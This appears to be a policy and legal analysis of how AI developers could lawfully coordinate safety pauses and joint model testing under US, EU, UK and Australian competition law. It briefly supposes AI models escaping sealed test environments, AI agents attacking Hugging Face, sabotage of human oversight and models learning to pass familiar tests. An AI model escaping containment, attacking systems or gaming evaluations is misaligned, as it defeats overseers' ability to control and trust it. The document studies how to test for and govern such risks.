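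Even if the subscribers prove an agreement, they can claim damages only for losses it caused. OpenAI's pauses followed its own security incidents. Anthropic postponed pretraining to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If both companies would have waited anyway, an agreement caused the subscribers no loss. The public evidence can show that the executives shared an opinion, but not that they accepted a common limit.

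### Drafting the terms of a pause

The executives' September statements specified none of the terms that Anthropic had called for in June. The draft below supplies them for developers A, B, C and D, who want a pause in case a model learns to escape from its test environment. The figures are invented.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An independent laboratory runs a model 100 times in a sealed environment. The pause starts if the model escapes in at least five runs. |
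| Scope | The developer stops training the failed model, using it internally and releasing it. The other three stop the same work on their newest unreleased models until the laboratory has tested them. Work on containment continues, and existing products stay on sale. |
| Longest duration | 10 working days for a model that has not failed and 40 for one that has, without renewal |
| Lifting condition | A model that passes the original test can continue at once. One that has failed needs 300 runs without an escape. |
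| Who decides | The laboratory, under published rules |
| Compliance | Evaluators inside each company tell the laboratory whether the company has complied, and nothing else. |
| Outsiders | If an outsider releases a comparable model, the pause ends within two working days and each developer decides alone what to do. |

Alaga and Schuett want the trigger for a pause to be set off rarely but still catch dangerous models. A model that escapes 10% of the time would fail the draft test in about 98% of attempts, while one that escapes 1% of the time would fail in about 0.3%. The laboratory needs to know these error rates before the developers sign, because a false alarm would make four companies pause at once.

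The condition for lifting the pause is stricter. A model that still escapes 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without an escape (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But if A could repeat the test without limit, that model would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A should therefore get another attempt only after changing the model or its safeguards.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have B pause because its model is similar to A's, possibly until A has solved its problem. Under the draft, B pauses only while the laboratory tests B's own model, and resumes as soon as the model passes. This avoids arguments about whether the two models are similar. It also gives B a much better defence in court, since its short pause serves a joint test.

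A developer that stops only its releases can still use a dangerous model internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Pausing only training would still let employees use a finished model to build its successor. The draft covers training, internal use and release, but developers worried only about recursive self-improvement could limit internal use and leave releases alone, which would disrupt their customers less.

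A time limit prevents the developers from keeping products off the market indefinitely by setting a test that nobody could pass. It also means that A could resume after 40 days even if its model still escaped. That sounds reckless, but A would still be responsible for its own decision, and the laboratory could publish the result. If the danger justifies a longer pause, a government should order it. The developers can use the break-even calculation to check whether even a 10-day pause is worth the loss to users.

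A testing laboratory with published rules should decide when a paused developer can resume, rather than the developers by vote. If four developers voted, three might want to keep the fourth out of the market, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a collective decision could itself raise antitrust concerns. The laboratory would have less room for favouritism, but the paused developer should still be able to ask a second laboratory to repeat a disputed test within a few days.

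Compliance is easiest to check for releases, because anyone can see a new product. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

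Verification therefore has to happen inside the company. A can give the laboratory a hash, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the paused model's weights. Any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the laboratory can detect it if it can check the model A is actually using. Alaga and Schuett suggest asking the companies that supply the computing power to confirm that this model matches the hash. But A could secretly train a copy, so the evaluators also need to see what A's computers are doing. They should not pass those details to B, C or D, who could use them to predict A's next launch.

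The draft has no financial penalties. If A breaks the pause, the laboratory announces it and the others may resume. This can be enough if distrust is the only thing keeping the developers from pausing. Otherwise the pause needs a penalty, which raises the legal risk.

The clause on outsiders is uncomfortable because it lets four companies resume just when a fifth has released something dangerous. But if they kept waiting, their customers could switch to the fifth company. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the developer behind it sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the pursuer comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it. A and its partners should therefore offer outsiders the test, the evidence of danger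 and a place in the scheme.

### Embedded evaluators and separate pauses

Before signing even this draft, the developers have to explain why embedded evaluators would not be enough. Amodei says such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They can examine the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents the company might prefer to keep quiet. If A is reluctant to wait only because it doubts that B is waiting, a public report from B's evaluators could solve the problem without A and B promising each other anything.

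Amodei compares evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to stop a company determined to continue. It matters less if their job is to inform rivals and the public, though they still need enough access and independence for people to believe them.

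Evaluators need to see the training logs to confirm that training has stopped, and access is already a problem. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi thinks the developers are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

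The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It claims METR gets part of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Evaluators can partly answer such doubts by disclosing who funds them and what they were not allowed to see. A developer could also give access to two evaluation teams with different funders.

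The other less restrictive alternative is for developers to pause separately. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer commit to a pause without discussing its plans with the others. The wording of an announcement matters. A developer that says "We have stopped training this model until it passes our containment test" has made its own decision and set its own condition, but one that says "We will stop if our three largest rivals stop too" has invited those rivals to reply.

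Anthropic's plans give a rough idea of how much companies can achieve by pausing separately. InfoCom reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may think the extra 46 to 76 days are worthwhile but not yet be willing to wait that long alone. Some of this gap may close without any agreement, since the 14 days are only a trial. A company can also easily recommend a long wait that its rivals would have to observe too.

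Amodei is asking Congress for the longer wait, so his rivals would not have to agree to it among themselves. He wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement, unless he meant only a pause without China.

For most dangers, developers should start with separate pauses and let embedded evaluators confirm them publicly. Each company keeps control of its own plans, and its rivals get the evidence they need to trust it. A joint pause is easier to justify when a failure in one model may affect the others and the developers need a few days to test them. If developers want to pause for months, but evidence that their rivals have paused would not be enough to persuade them to do so, they should ask for a law.

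## Getting the arrangement reviewed before it starts

Developers A, B and C can carefully justify testing each other's unreleased models and still misjudge how a competition authority will see the plan. No law makes them ask first, but authorities in several countries will review a plan before it starts. Some give only an opinion, while others give protection that holds up in court. The developers need to know which they are getting, because an opinion does not stop subscribers from suing. An approval in one country also has no legal effect in another.

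### Seven procedures compared

| Procedure | What the developers submit | Who decides | Time | What becomes public | Protection, and against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US business review letter** | The full plan, all contracts and any oral understandings | Justice Department | Often months | The request, the letter and most supporting documents | A statement that the department does not currently intend to sue. States and private plaintiffs still can. |
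| **US advisory opinion** | The plan, the companies' names and all material facts | FTC commissioners, or FTC staff on simpler questions | Often months | The request and the opinion | The FTC will not act against companies that relied in good faith on the commissioners' opinion. Others still can. |
| **US research notification** | The participants' names and the project's nature and aims, within 90 days of signing | Nobody | No waiting period | A short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | Single instead of treble damages in federal and state antitrust suits |
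| **US defence agreement (section 708)** | A draft written in meetings that a government official chairs | The sponsoring agency and the Attorney General | About three months in 2020 | Notices of meetings, the agreement and the Attorney General's finding | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones |
| **EU guidance letter** | The plan and the companies' own legal assessment | European Commission | No deadline | A version without business secrets | The Commission takes its letter into account later. Courts and national authorities may disagree. |
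| **UK open-door guidance** | A proposed environmental agreement and the companies' own assessment | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | No deadline | A summary of the advice | The CMA does not expect to act if the companies follow its advice. Private claims remain possible. |
| **Australian authorisation** | Evidence of public benefits and harms | Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Six months, with possible extensions | The application, comments and decision | Immunity under Australian competition law, including from private claims |

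### How the American procedures work

The Justice Department gives business review letters only for conduct that has not started. It can decline to give a view, and it may keep the documents and use them in an investigation even if the companies withdraw their request. According to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case against companies that disclosed their plan fully and received a favourable letter. It can still bring a civil case if it changes its mind.

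In 2020 the department reviewed Avanci's plan to license many companies' 5G patents as a package. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* notes that the department thought the plan unlikely to harm competition, and that a key safeguard was each patent owner's freedom to license separately. A, B and C could offer a similar safeguard by leaving each company free to have its models tested by anyone else.

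A change of leadership can make a letter less reliable, because a letter from one head of the Antitrust Division does not oblige the next to agree. Omeed Assefi was acting head in the spring of 2026, and Stanley Woodward was in charge by September. President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub for the job in July, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

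The usual complaint about the letters and FTC opinions is that they are slow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that they often take months, too long for urgent work. But in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. That July the Justice Department cleared a plan by six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, to exchange information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices. The agencies could make the same promise for AI safety without any new law.

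An FTC advisory opinion works much like a business review letter, but the rules for getting one are stricter. The FTC will not answer hypothetical questions, and it normally refuses if a government agency is already investigating substantially the same conduct. Only an opinion from the commissioners protects a company that relies on it. The commissioners can overrule advice from their staff.

Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act is much simpler because it requires no approval. The companies send the two agencies a notice, and the government publishes a summary. Courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research even without a notice, but the companies have to file one to limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers, filing would reduce the award from $150 million to $50 million.

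The Act gives participants no protection if they divide up markets, restrict how any of them sells its own products, or exchange price and cost information that the research does not require.

The strongest existing protection in the United States comes from section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president organise industry for national defence. Much of that law expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress exempted section 708 from the expiry clause, so it stays in force until Congress repeals it. The government has to take the lead:

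1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence.
2. The official announces meetings with the companies and chairs them, and the antitrust agencies monitor the talks.
3. The official certifies that the resulting agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General consults the FTC's chair and has to find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor separate action could reasonably achieve the purpose.
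5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

In May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on a section 708 agreement for making and distributing medical supplies, which took effect in August. A company sued over what it did under a section 708 agreement still has to prove that it kept to the terms, but if it does, it wins even against private plaintiffs.

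### Europe, Britain and Australia

Since 2004, companies in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the Article 101(3) conditions. The Commission will give informal guidance if a question is new and important enough, but it issued its first guidance letters only in July 2025. One concerned port operators that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together, and the other carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group.

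The carmakers' letter shows that a European view counts for little in the United States. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a senior Justice Department official called the Commission's support for the group "unfortunate" and warned that US law would probably treat similar groups as buyers' cartels, which are illegal per se.

The British authority, the CMA, is more welcoming, but only to environmental agreements. Under guidance from 2023, companies can discuss a draft with the CMA, which does not expect to fine them later if it raised no concerns or they dealt with those it raised. The Fairtrade Foundation was the first to do this. It wanted supermarkets to make joint long-term commitments to buy Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa. The CMA could extend the practice to AI safety, since AI developers also want to do something for the public but are afraid to discuss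 it with their rivals.

Australia goes furthest, because its competition regulator, the ACCC, can authorise even an agreement that would otherwise be a cartel if the public benefits outweigh the harm, including harm to competition. Safety counts directly as a public benefit, and the people who benefit do not have to be customers. The ACCC publishes the application, invites comments and issues a draft decision before the final one. If it misses its deadline, the law treats the authorisation as granted. It can also give interim permission, as it did within days in March 2020 when supermarkets wanted to coordinate supplies.

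### Joint testing by three developers

Suppose A, B and C want to test each other's next flagship models under the contract described earlier. Each will wait up to 15 working days for the others' reports and then decide alone whether to release its model.

A, B and C should begin with a notification under the research act, which covers systematic study and the exchange of research information. According to Just Security, notification is unlikely to be generally available for AI, because formal contracts often do not suit such fast-moving work. That objection does not apply to A, B and C, who already have a written contract and a timetable, though it is fair for an engineer who wants to warn a colleague at another company the same day.

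The companies' promise not to release a model until the reports arrive probably falls under the act's exclusions, because it restricts how each company sells its own product. If it does, their damages would be limited for a claim about the tests but not for one about the delay. Their rule that testers may not work on a competing product for six months is safer, because the act lets participants limit other research when this is reasonably necessary to protect their confidential information.

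The companies could remove the wait from the contract and let each one decide whether to hold its model until the reports arrive. If they think the tests would be useless without a firm promise to wait, they should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter that covers the promise. The request would include the contract, the list of tests and the results of their pilot, in which rivals' teams found six serious flaws that an independent laboratory had missed. It should also explain why the companies could not lend the laboratory their tools instead, because the department will look for a less restrictive alternative and leaving this out would weaken the rest of the request.

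The companies can ask the department to keep trade secrets out of the public file, but they should assume that customers will read the rest. If the department takes five months to answer, the companies can run tests in the meantime that do not delay any release.

In Europe, A, B and C would have to assess the plan themselves. The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, but three leading developers would probably exceed that. They have a good case for a guidance letter, since the Commission has never ruled on joint testing of unreleased AI models. Britain's open-door policy doesn't cover their agreement because it has nothing to do with the environment. Australian authorisation would protect them from private claims there, but six months of public proceedings may not be worthwhile for a wait of at most three weeks.

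A section 708 agreement would be excessive for this plan. The best combination is a notification and a business review letter in the United States, and a written self-assessment and a request for guidance in Europe. An American subscriber could still sue for treble damages over the wait, though a favourable letter might help the defence.

### Why a pause fits few of these procedures

A pause that starts when a model fails a test cannot wait months for a letter from the authority. Developers could instead submit the scheme's rules in advance, including the trigger, the maximum length and the condition for resuming. The authority would then review the scheme once, and each pause under it could start immediately.

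A pause poses a harder legal problem. The Justice Department is unlikely to promise in writing not to challenge an agreement that a court might find illegal per se. If it replied that it might sue, the letter would be public and plaintiffs could quote it. The research act excludes agreements on what participants produce and sell. In Europe, a pause would probably be a restriction by object, and the Commission has little reason to approve one informally when the companies would have to prove all four conditions of Article 101(3).

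Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could in principle cover a pause. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an official could plausibly apply it to models that can shut down a power grid. The Attorney General would also have to consider whether developers could achieve the same purpose by pausing separately or through an agreement that restricts competition less. But governments have used section 708 to get more of something, such as medical supplies or ships for military cargo, and a pause would reduce output. An administration would also have to want the pause enough to sponsor it.

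Australian authorisation suits a pause better than any other option in the table, because the ACCC could weigh the danger directly against the delay. But nearly all decisions about a pause would be made in the United States, where the authorisation would not protect the developers.

### What American officials have offered

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 without offering a replacement. Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, dissented and warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidelines, and accepted comments until 24 April. Eichelberger (2026) reports in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* that in March Assefi called "clear, stable guidance" a critical part of enforcement.

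Three of the comments said a lot that is useful about AI. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore the old safety zone for companies whose combined market share is no more than 20%. For joint research, it proposes a limit of 25%, and companies that later exceed it would stay protected for two years. Five start-ups with 3% each would qualify under either limit, but two market leaders with 25% each would not. Another safety zone in the old guidelines might suit leading developers better, because it protected joint research whatever the participants' market shares, as long as at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it.

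Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, proposes antitrust protection based on the type of activity. In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department of Justice* (2026), he asks the agencies to say that they ordinarily will not challenge joint research, safety testing or technical standards for AI. He thinks the greatest danger is that companies will give up useful projects because they cannot tell whether the projects are legal. The agencies would not see that loss, because abandoned projects do not lead to cases.

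The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* focuses on AI safety and security. It argues that the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats is too narrow because it deals with things like threat signatures and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. It calls for a safe harbour that would also include models that misbehave without any attacker.

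None of these proposals would protect a general slowdown, which some AI executives appear to want. Abbott expressly excludes naked agreements on output, and the International Center for Law & Economics would exclude anything illegal per se, even though both want the agencies to be much more relaxed about collaboration.

Woodward said on 17 September 2026 that the government was considering an update to the 2014 statement. He also said that no AI company had contacted his office, although any of the leading laboratories could have a meeting, according to the Argentine news outlet Perfil. By 7 October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators, Law360 reported, but they wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown rather than the department's review of a particular plan.

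The agencies' inquiry had still not settled the matter by mid-November, when contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection were asking for guidance, review letters and advisory opinions. Several experts in the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), published in July, had already asked for the return of safe harbours. One particularly regretted the loss of the 1996 health care rules on exchanging prices and costs, which lawyers in many other industries had relied on for nearly three decades.

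### The exemption proposed in Congress

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have tried to give developers firmer protection. They filed an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered a similar amendment in the House (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

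The separate bill covers six kinds of risk. Three are that AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, that it might disrupt critical infrastructure, and that it might escape the control of the people responsible for it. A fourth is that it might improve itself in a way that makes such events substantially more likely. The other two are theft or hostile use by countries such as China and Russia, and weaknesses that let intruders in.

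For these risks, companies could exchange information and help each other. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The bill protects the agreements themselves, while the July amendment had protected only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such delays.

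Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. A company that received a rival's information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. A summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) presents these conditions as strict safeguards and lists Google, a defendant in the subscribers' lawsuit, among the bill's supporters.

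A Just Security article gives an example of a delay that the bill might allow. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each would fear losing customers to the others. Under the bill, they could agree together on 90 days. The article was written by people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors, so it isn't neutral, but the example is strong because the companies would be waiting for a specific outside test.

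The bill would work much less well for a long pause. Suppose three leading developers tell the department on Monday that they will hold back all models with advanced hacking abilities for a year, starting Tuesday. The bill sets no waiting period or maximum duration, and nobody has to approve the plan. The department could not publish the notice. If the pause cost users $2 billion a month, as in the earlier example, they would lose $24 billion without necessarily knowing why.

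The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the pause if the developers failed to prove their purpose, or if the pause was likely to increase the overall security risk. But the bill does not require anyone to compare the benefits with the costs, so a year-long pause that reduced expected harm by $1 billion could keep its exemption even if it cost more than that. The developers also do not have to show that a shorter pause or joint testing would have been much less effective. Section 708 is stricter on this point, since the Attorney General has to consider less anticompetitive alternatives before an agreement takes effect.

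The bill's exemption for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but the bill does not state the same limits for coordinated delays. Developers that jointly refused to supply their newest models to a start-up might call that a limit on deployment. They would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, and a court might well not believe them, but Congress could easily apply the same limits to delays.

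The exemption would still leave the companies with some legal uncertainty. A subscriber could sue, and the developers would have to produce evidence of their good faith, possibly at a trial. If they failed, they would still face treble damages. The exemption would also fit only part of the three developers' joint test. Tests for sabotage of human oversight match one of the six risks, but tests for help with ordinary fraud probably match none of them.

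The defence bill seemed a quick way to pass the exemption because Congress passes one every year. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version of the exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by early December.

### Whether developers need an exemption

The best argument for Amodei's narrow waiver is that developers already avoid conversations that are probably legal. According to Just Security, the head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Guidance might reassure developers' lawyers about the Justice Department, but it would not stop a private suit. After the agencies published their cyber statement in 2014, Congress still thought it necessary to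 pass a law in 2015.

Altman, however, said that OpenAI could start work without an exemption. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited aviation as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety, according to Perfil. Aviation is a good precedent for sharing accident reports and test methods, but not much of one for a pause, because airlines that share safety data do not normally agree to fly less.

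Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, who made the "moat-digging" remark, said he would be deeply sceptical of any request for an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. His suspicion is reasonable where rules would burden start-ups more than large developers. It is less persuasive against an exemption that lets developers warn each other of attacks, which would not burden start-ups and could help them if they were allowed to take part. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies share the concern that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

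Some U.S. Chamber of Commerce contributors preferred guidance to an exemption, one of them because outdated guidance is easier to amend or withdraw than a law. That helps when the technology may look quite different in a year. But another contributor wished for more confidence in today's agencies, and a third asked for "prompt (!)" answers. According to Mondaq, an agency's interpretation also cannot create a new exemption.

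Guidance and fast review letters are probably enough for joint tests and technical warnings. The legal case for these measures is already good, and an official statement would mainly help cautious lawyers approve them. But guidance cannot make a pause of more than a few days legal if the courts regard it as a naked limit on output. If Congress wants to allow such pauses, it should amend the Schiff–Banks bill to require a maximum duration, a public version of the notice and a search for less restrictive alternatives.

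A, B and C could also settle part of the dispute themselves by submitting their joint test for review. A quick, favourable answer would weaken the case for a testing exemption, while a refusal or a year of silence would give Congress much better evidence for one than it has now. The developers say legal uncertainty is holding back useful work, yet in mid-September none of them had asked for a meeting. They may have had good reasons, since a request takes months, reveals their plans and leaves subscribers free to sue.

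## Keeping records, monitoring effects and ending the arrangement

Developers A, B and C justified their joint test with a pilot in which rivals' testers found six serious flaws that an independent laboratory had missed. A year later, the laboratory may have better tools and find all six itself. The companies would then have no good reason to show each other their unreleased models, even if the original justification was sound.

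The market and the members can change too. If an outsider that was a year behind now sells comparable models, customers can switch to it while A, B and C wait for test results. A member may also get new owners who are less patient. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Outside shareholders might object to delays that its founders would accept. A, B and C therefore have to compare their predictions with what happened, so they need to keep records from the start.

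### What to write down

Each meeting needs an agenda in advance and minutes that state who came, what they discussed and whether anyone objected. A separate log should list every report the companies exchange, with the sender, the recipients, the date and what the recipients did about it. Each developer should also record its own release decisions and the reasons for them, and keep that file from its rivals. An entry in A's file might read:

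> 14 May 2027. We are delaying the release by six working days to fix the flaw that B's team described in report 17. We would do this even if B and C released their models tomorrow. We have not told them the new date.

The second sentence matters most because it records that A decided alone. A has to write it when it makes the decision, because a court would give little weight to a reason A's lawyers supplied after a customer sued. The court would also compare the entry with A's managers' emails.

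Some lawyers may fear that minutes will help plaintiffs, and the minutes will if they show that the companies discussed launch dates. But without minutes of its 2026 safety talks with Anthropic and Google, for example, OpenAI would have to rely on its employees' memories to show what the talks covered.

### Who should attend

As with written reports, meetings should involve safety engineers but not commercial managers. Each company also needs a lawyer present who can stop a discussion. Because those lawyers work for the companies, an independent monitor should chair the meetings, write the minutes and keep the log.

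It may be hard to find a monitor whom critics trust. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that in September David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A, B and C could avoid part of this dispute by leaving the technical work to evaluators and hiring a retired judge or former competition official to watch the meetings.

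Developers can also invite the Justice Department and the FTC to their meetings and send them every agenda. Companies are less likely to discuss prices in front of an official, but an official who attends and says nothing has not approved the measure.

### The COVID-19 agreement in operation

During the pandemic, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran the agreement under which medical suppliers cooperated, using section 708 of the Defense Production Act. There are few recent precedents. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by Congress's audit office, covered seven agencies and found that only FEMA had set up a new voluntary agreement with industry since 2018.

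The companies could discuss supply chains, manufacturing capacity and even "pricing considerations", according to FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021). Rivals normally have to avoid such topics, so the rules in FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) were strict:

- A FEMA official called or approved every meeting, set the agenda and made sure people kept to it.
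- Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC could attend any meeting and review any proposed action. If they saw an antitrust problem, they had to warn the committee as soon as possible.
- Both agencies and all participants received a written record of each meeting.
- Companies had to keep minutes, messages to each other and even drafts for five years, and hand them over on request.
- FEMA had to announce open meetings in advance. It could announce a closed meeting up to ten days afterwards, with its reasons for closing it.

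Companies could act jointly under the agreement only after FEMA had written a plan for a particular need and the Attorney General had found that no less anticompetitive plan would work. Companies then signed up to that plan separately. In January 2021 the only plan covered protective equipment such as masks, and in May FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021) announced four more. When FEMA ended a plan, the companies lost their antitrust defence for anything they did under it afterwards.

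FEMA appears to have followed the rules on publicity, though sometimes only barely. FEMA (2020) announced a 21 December meeting on 31 December, and FEMA (2021) reported a September 2021 meeting after seven days. But these notices don't show whether the meetings got more masks to hospitals, or whether companies misused what they learned about each other's capacity. AI developers should publish results as well as meeting dates.

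FEMA also decided who could join. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, asked to take part, and FEMA replied that it would invite any relevant organisation, according to MedTech Dive. Unlike A, B and C, the suppliers could not vote to keep a competitor out.

A company could leave with 15 days' written notice, and the Attorney General could remove a company or end the whole agreement at any time. The agreement was due to expire after five years, in August 2025, and renewal needed the Attorney General's approval. A, B and C can copy most of these rules in a contract. They can let their monitor suspend the measure, though they cannot give themselves a government supervisor.

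### Temporary talks and lawyers' advice

Hanley and Rao present structured safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Practising lawyers focus on reducing the companies' legal risks. Mondaq advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges, make their own decisions, set rules for participation and governance, and consider whom the measure might exclude. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists risks outside antitrust law, including the loss of trade secrets, disputes over liability and directors' duties to their own company.

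The two approaches differ on whether the law needs to change. Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption, while Mondaq leaves open whether existing law and guidance will be enough. Hanley and Rao also treat the talks as a stopgap that ends when the government takes the lead, whereas Mondaq's advice has no end date.

A, B and C should follow Hanley and Rao on the second point. The companies' contract could state that the joint test ends once a law requires equivalent tests, because the agreement would then restrict the companies without making anyone safer.

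### What to measure

The companies should choose their indicators before the first test, or they will be tempted to pick whichever ones look good later.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the developer had missed | Reports of faults that are not already in the developer's own records, graded by severity | Testers can raise the count with trivial reports |
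| Fixes | Faults that no longer appear when the monitor has the test repeated | A filter may block the test and leave the fault in place |
| Time to fix | Days from the report to a successful repeat test | Many easy repairs can hide a slow, important one |
| Release delays | Days beyond the date in the developer's earlier plan | The developer may have written a slow plan on purpose |
| Prices | Changes at A, B and C compared with changes at outsiders | Outsiders may raise their prices because A, B and C did |
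| Entry and departures | Applications and refusals, and developers that leave the measure or the market | A start-up may fail for unrelated reasons |

Only the monitor should see all the release plans and prices.

Delays are especially easy to blame on the wrong cause. Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, but if a joint measure had been running, the delay would have looked like an effect of that measure. According to Townhall, Sacks argued that after the attack on Hugging Face, it was good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. If he is right, developers would have accepted some delay to please their customers even without a joint measure.

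### A twelve-month review

In a hypothetical example, A, B and C each release one model in the first year of their joint test. Their testers share 40 findings, nine of which are new to the recipient and lead to a fix. The releases are delayed by three weeks on average, and the companies refuse entry to D, a small developer.

The monitor first looks at the other 31 findings. The recipients already knew about 22 of them and could not reproduce five. The last four are new faults that nobody has fixed, so the companies need to explain why they released the models anyway.

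The monitor then asks what the rivals' testers added. The independent laboratory tested the same models and found five of the nine faults, so only four fixes depended on giving rivals access to the models.

The companies' earlier plans show that each would have spent one week on final tests anyway, so the joint test added two weeks per release. If a week's delay costs the users of one model $100 million, delaying three models by two weeks costs $600 million. The laboratory could have found its five faults within the week already planned, so the extra delay produced only four of the nine fixes, at $150 million each. Dividing the cost among all nine would give about $67 million each. Paying $150 million may be worthwhile to stop a model from attacking hospital computers, but not to fix a flaw that exposes a few users' files.

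The contract allows a wait of at most 15 working days, so an average of three weeks means every release waited the full period. The testers found the last of the nine faults on the eighth day, according to their log. A limit of ten working days would have given them enough time to find all nine, halved the extra delay and reduced the cost of each of the four fixes to $75 million.

Whether the companies can justify refusing D depends on the reason recorded in the minutes. If D failed a security check, they can tell it what to correct and let it apply again. If the only recorded reason is that D "is not yet a leading developer", the refusal is hard to defend, because D's customers need safe models too and A, B and C have a commercial reason to keep D small. The laboratory could test D's models and share the test methods with D without showing it anyone else's unreleased model.

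| Evidence | Continue | Narrow | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals' testers add | Most of the fixes | Four of the nine fixes | Nothing that the laboratory misses |
| Use of the waiting time | Serious faults still turn up in the third week | The last one turns up on day 8 | Companies agree to keep waiting after the reports arrive |
| Refusal of D | D has a security problem that it can correct | There was no good reason, and the companies now admit D | There was no good reason, and they still refuse |

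A, B and C should narrow the measure by cutting the wait to ten days, giving D a way to join, and lending the laboratory any tool that can safely be used outside the company. One result in the last column could be enough to end the measure.

The developers should not read too much into a small change in the number of faults found in the second year. If the test finds nine faults a year on average, the yearly count will usually vary between five and 14 by chance alone. A fall to zero would be more significant, but it could mean that the developers have learned to find these faults themselves or that their models have learned to pass familiar tests. To find out which, the monitor can plant ten known faults in a copy of a model and count how many the testers catch.

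### Expiry, exit and new incidents

Five years is too long for an AI agreement if developers replace their models every six months. The joint test should expire after twelve months unless each company decides, after reading the review, to join again. It should expire even if the review is late, since the companies could otherwise prolong the test by postponing the review.

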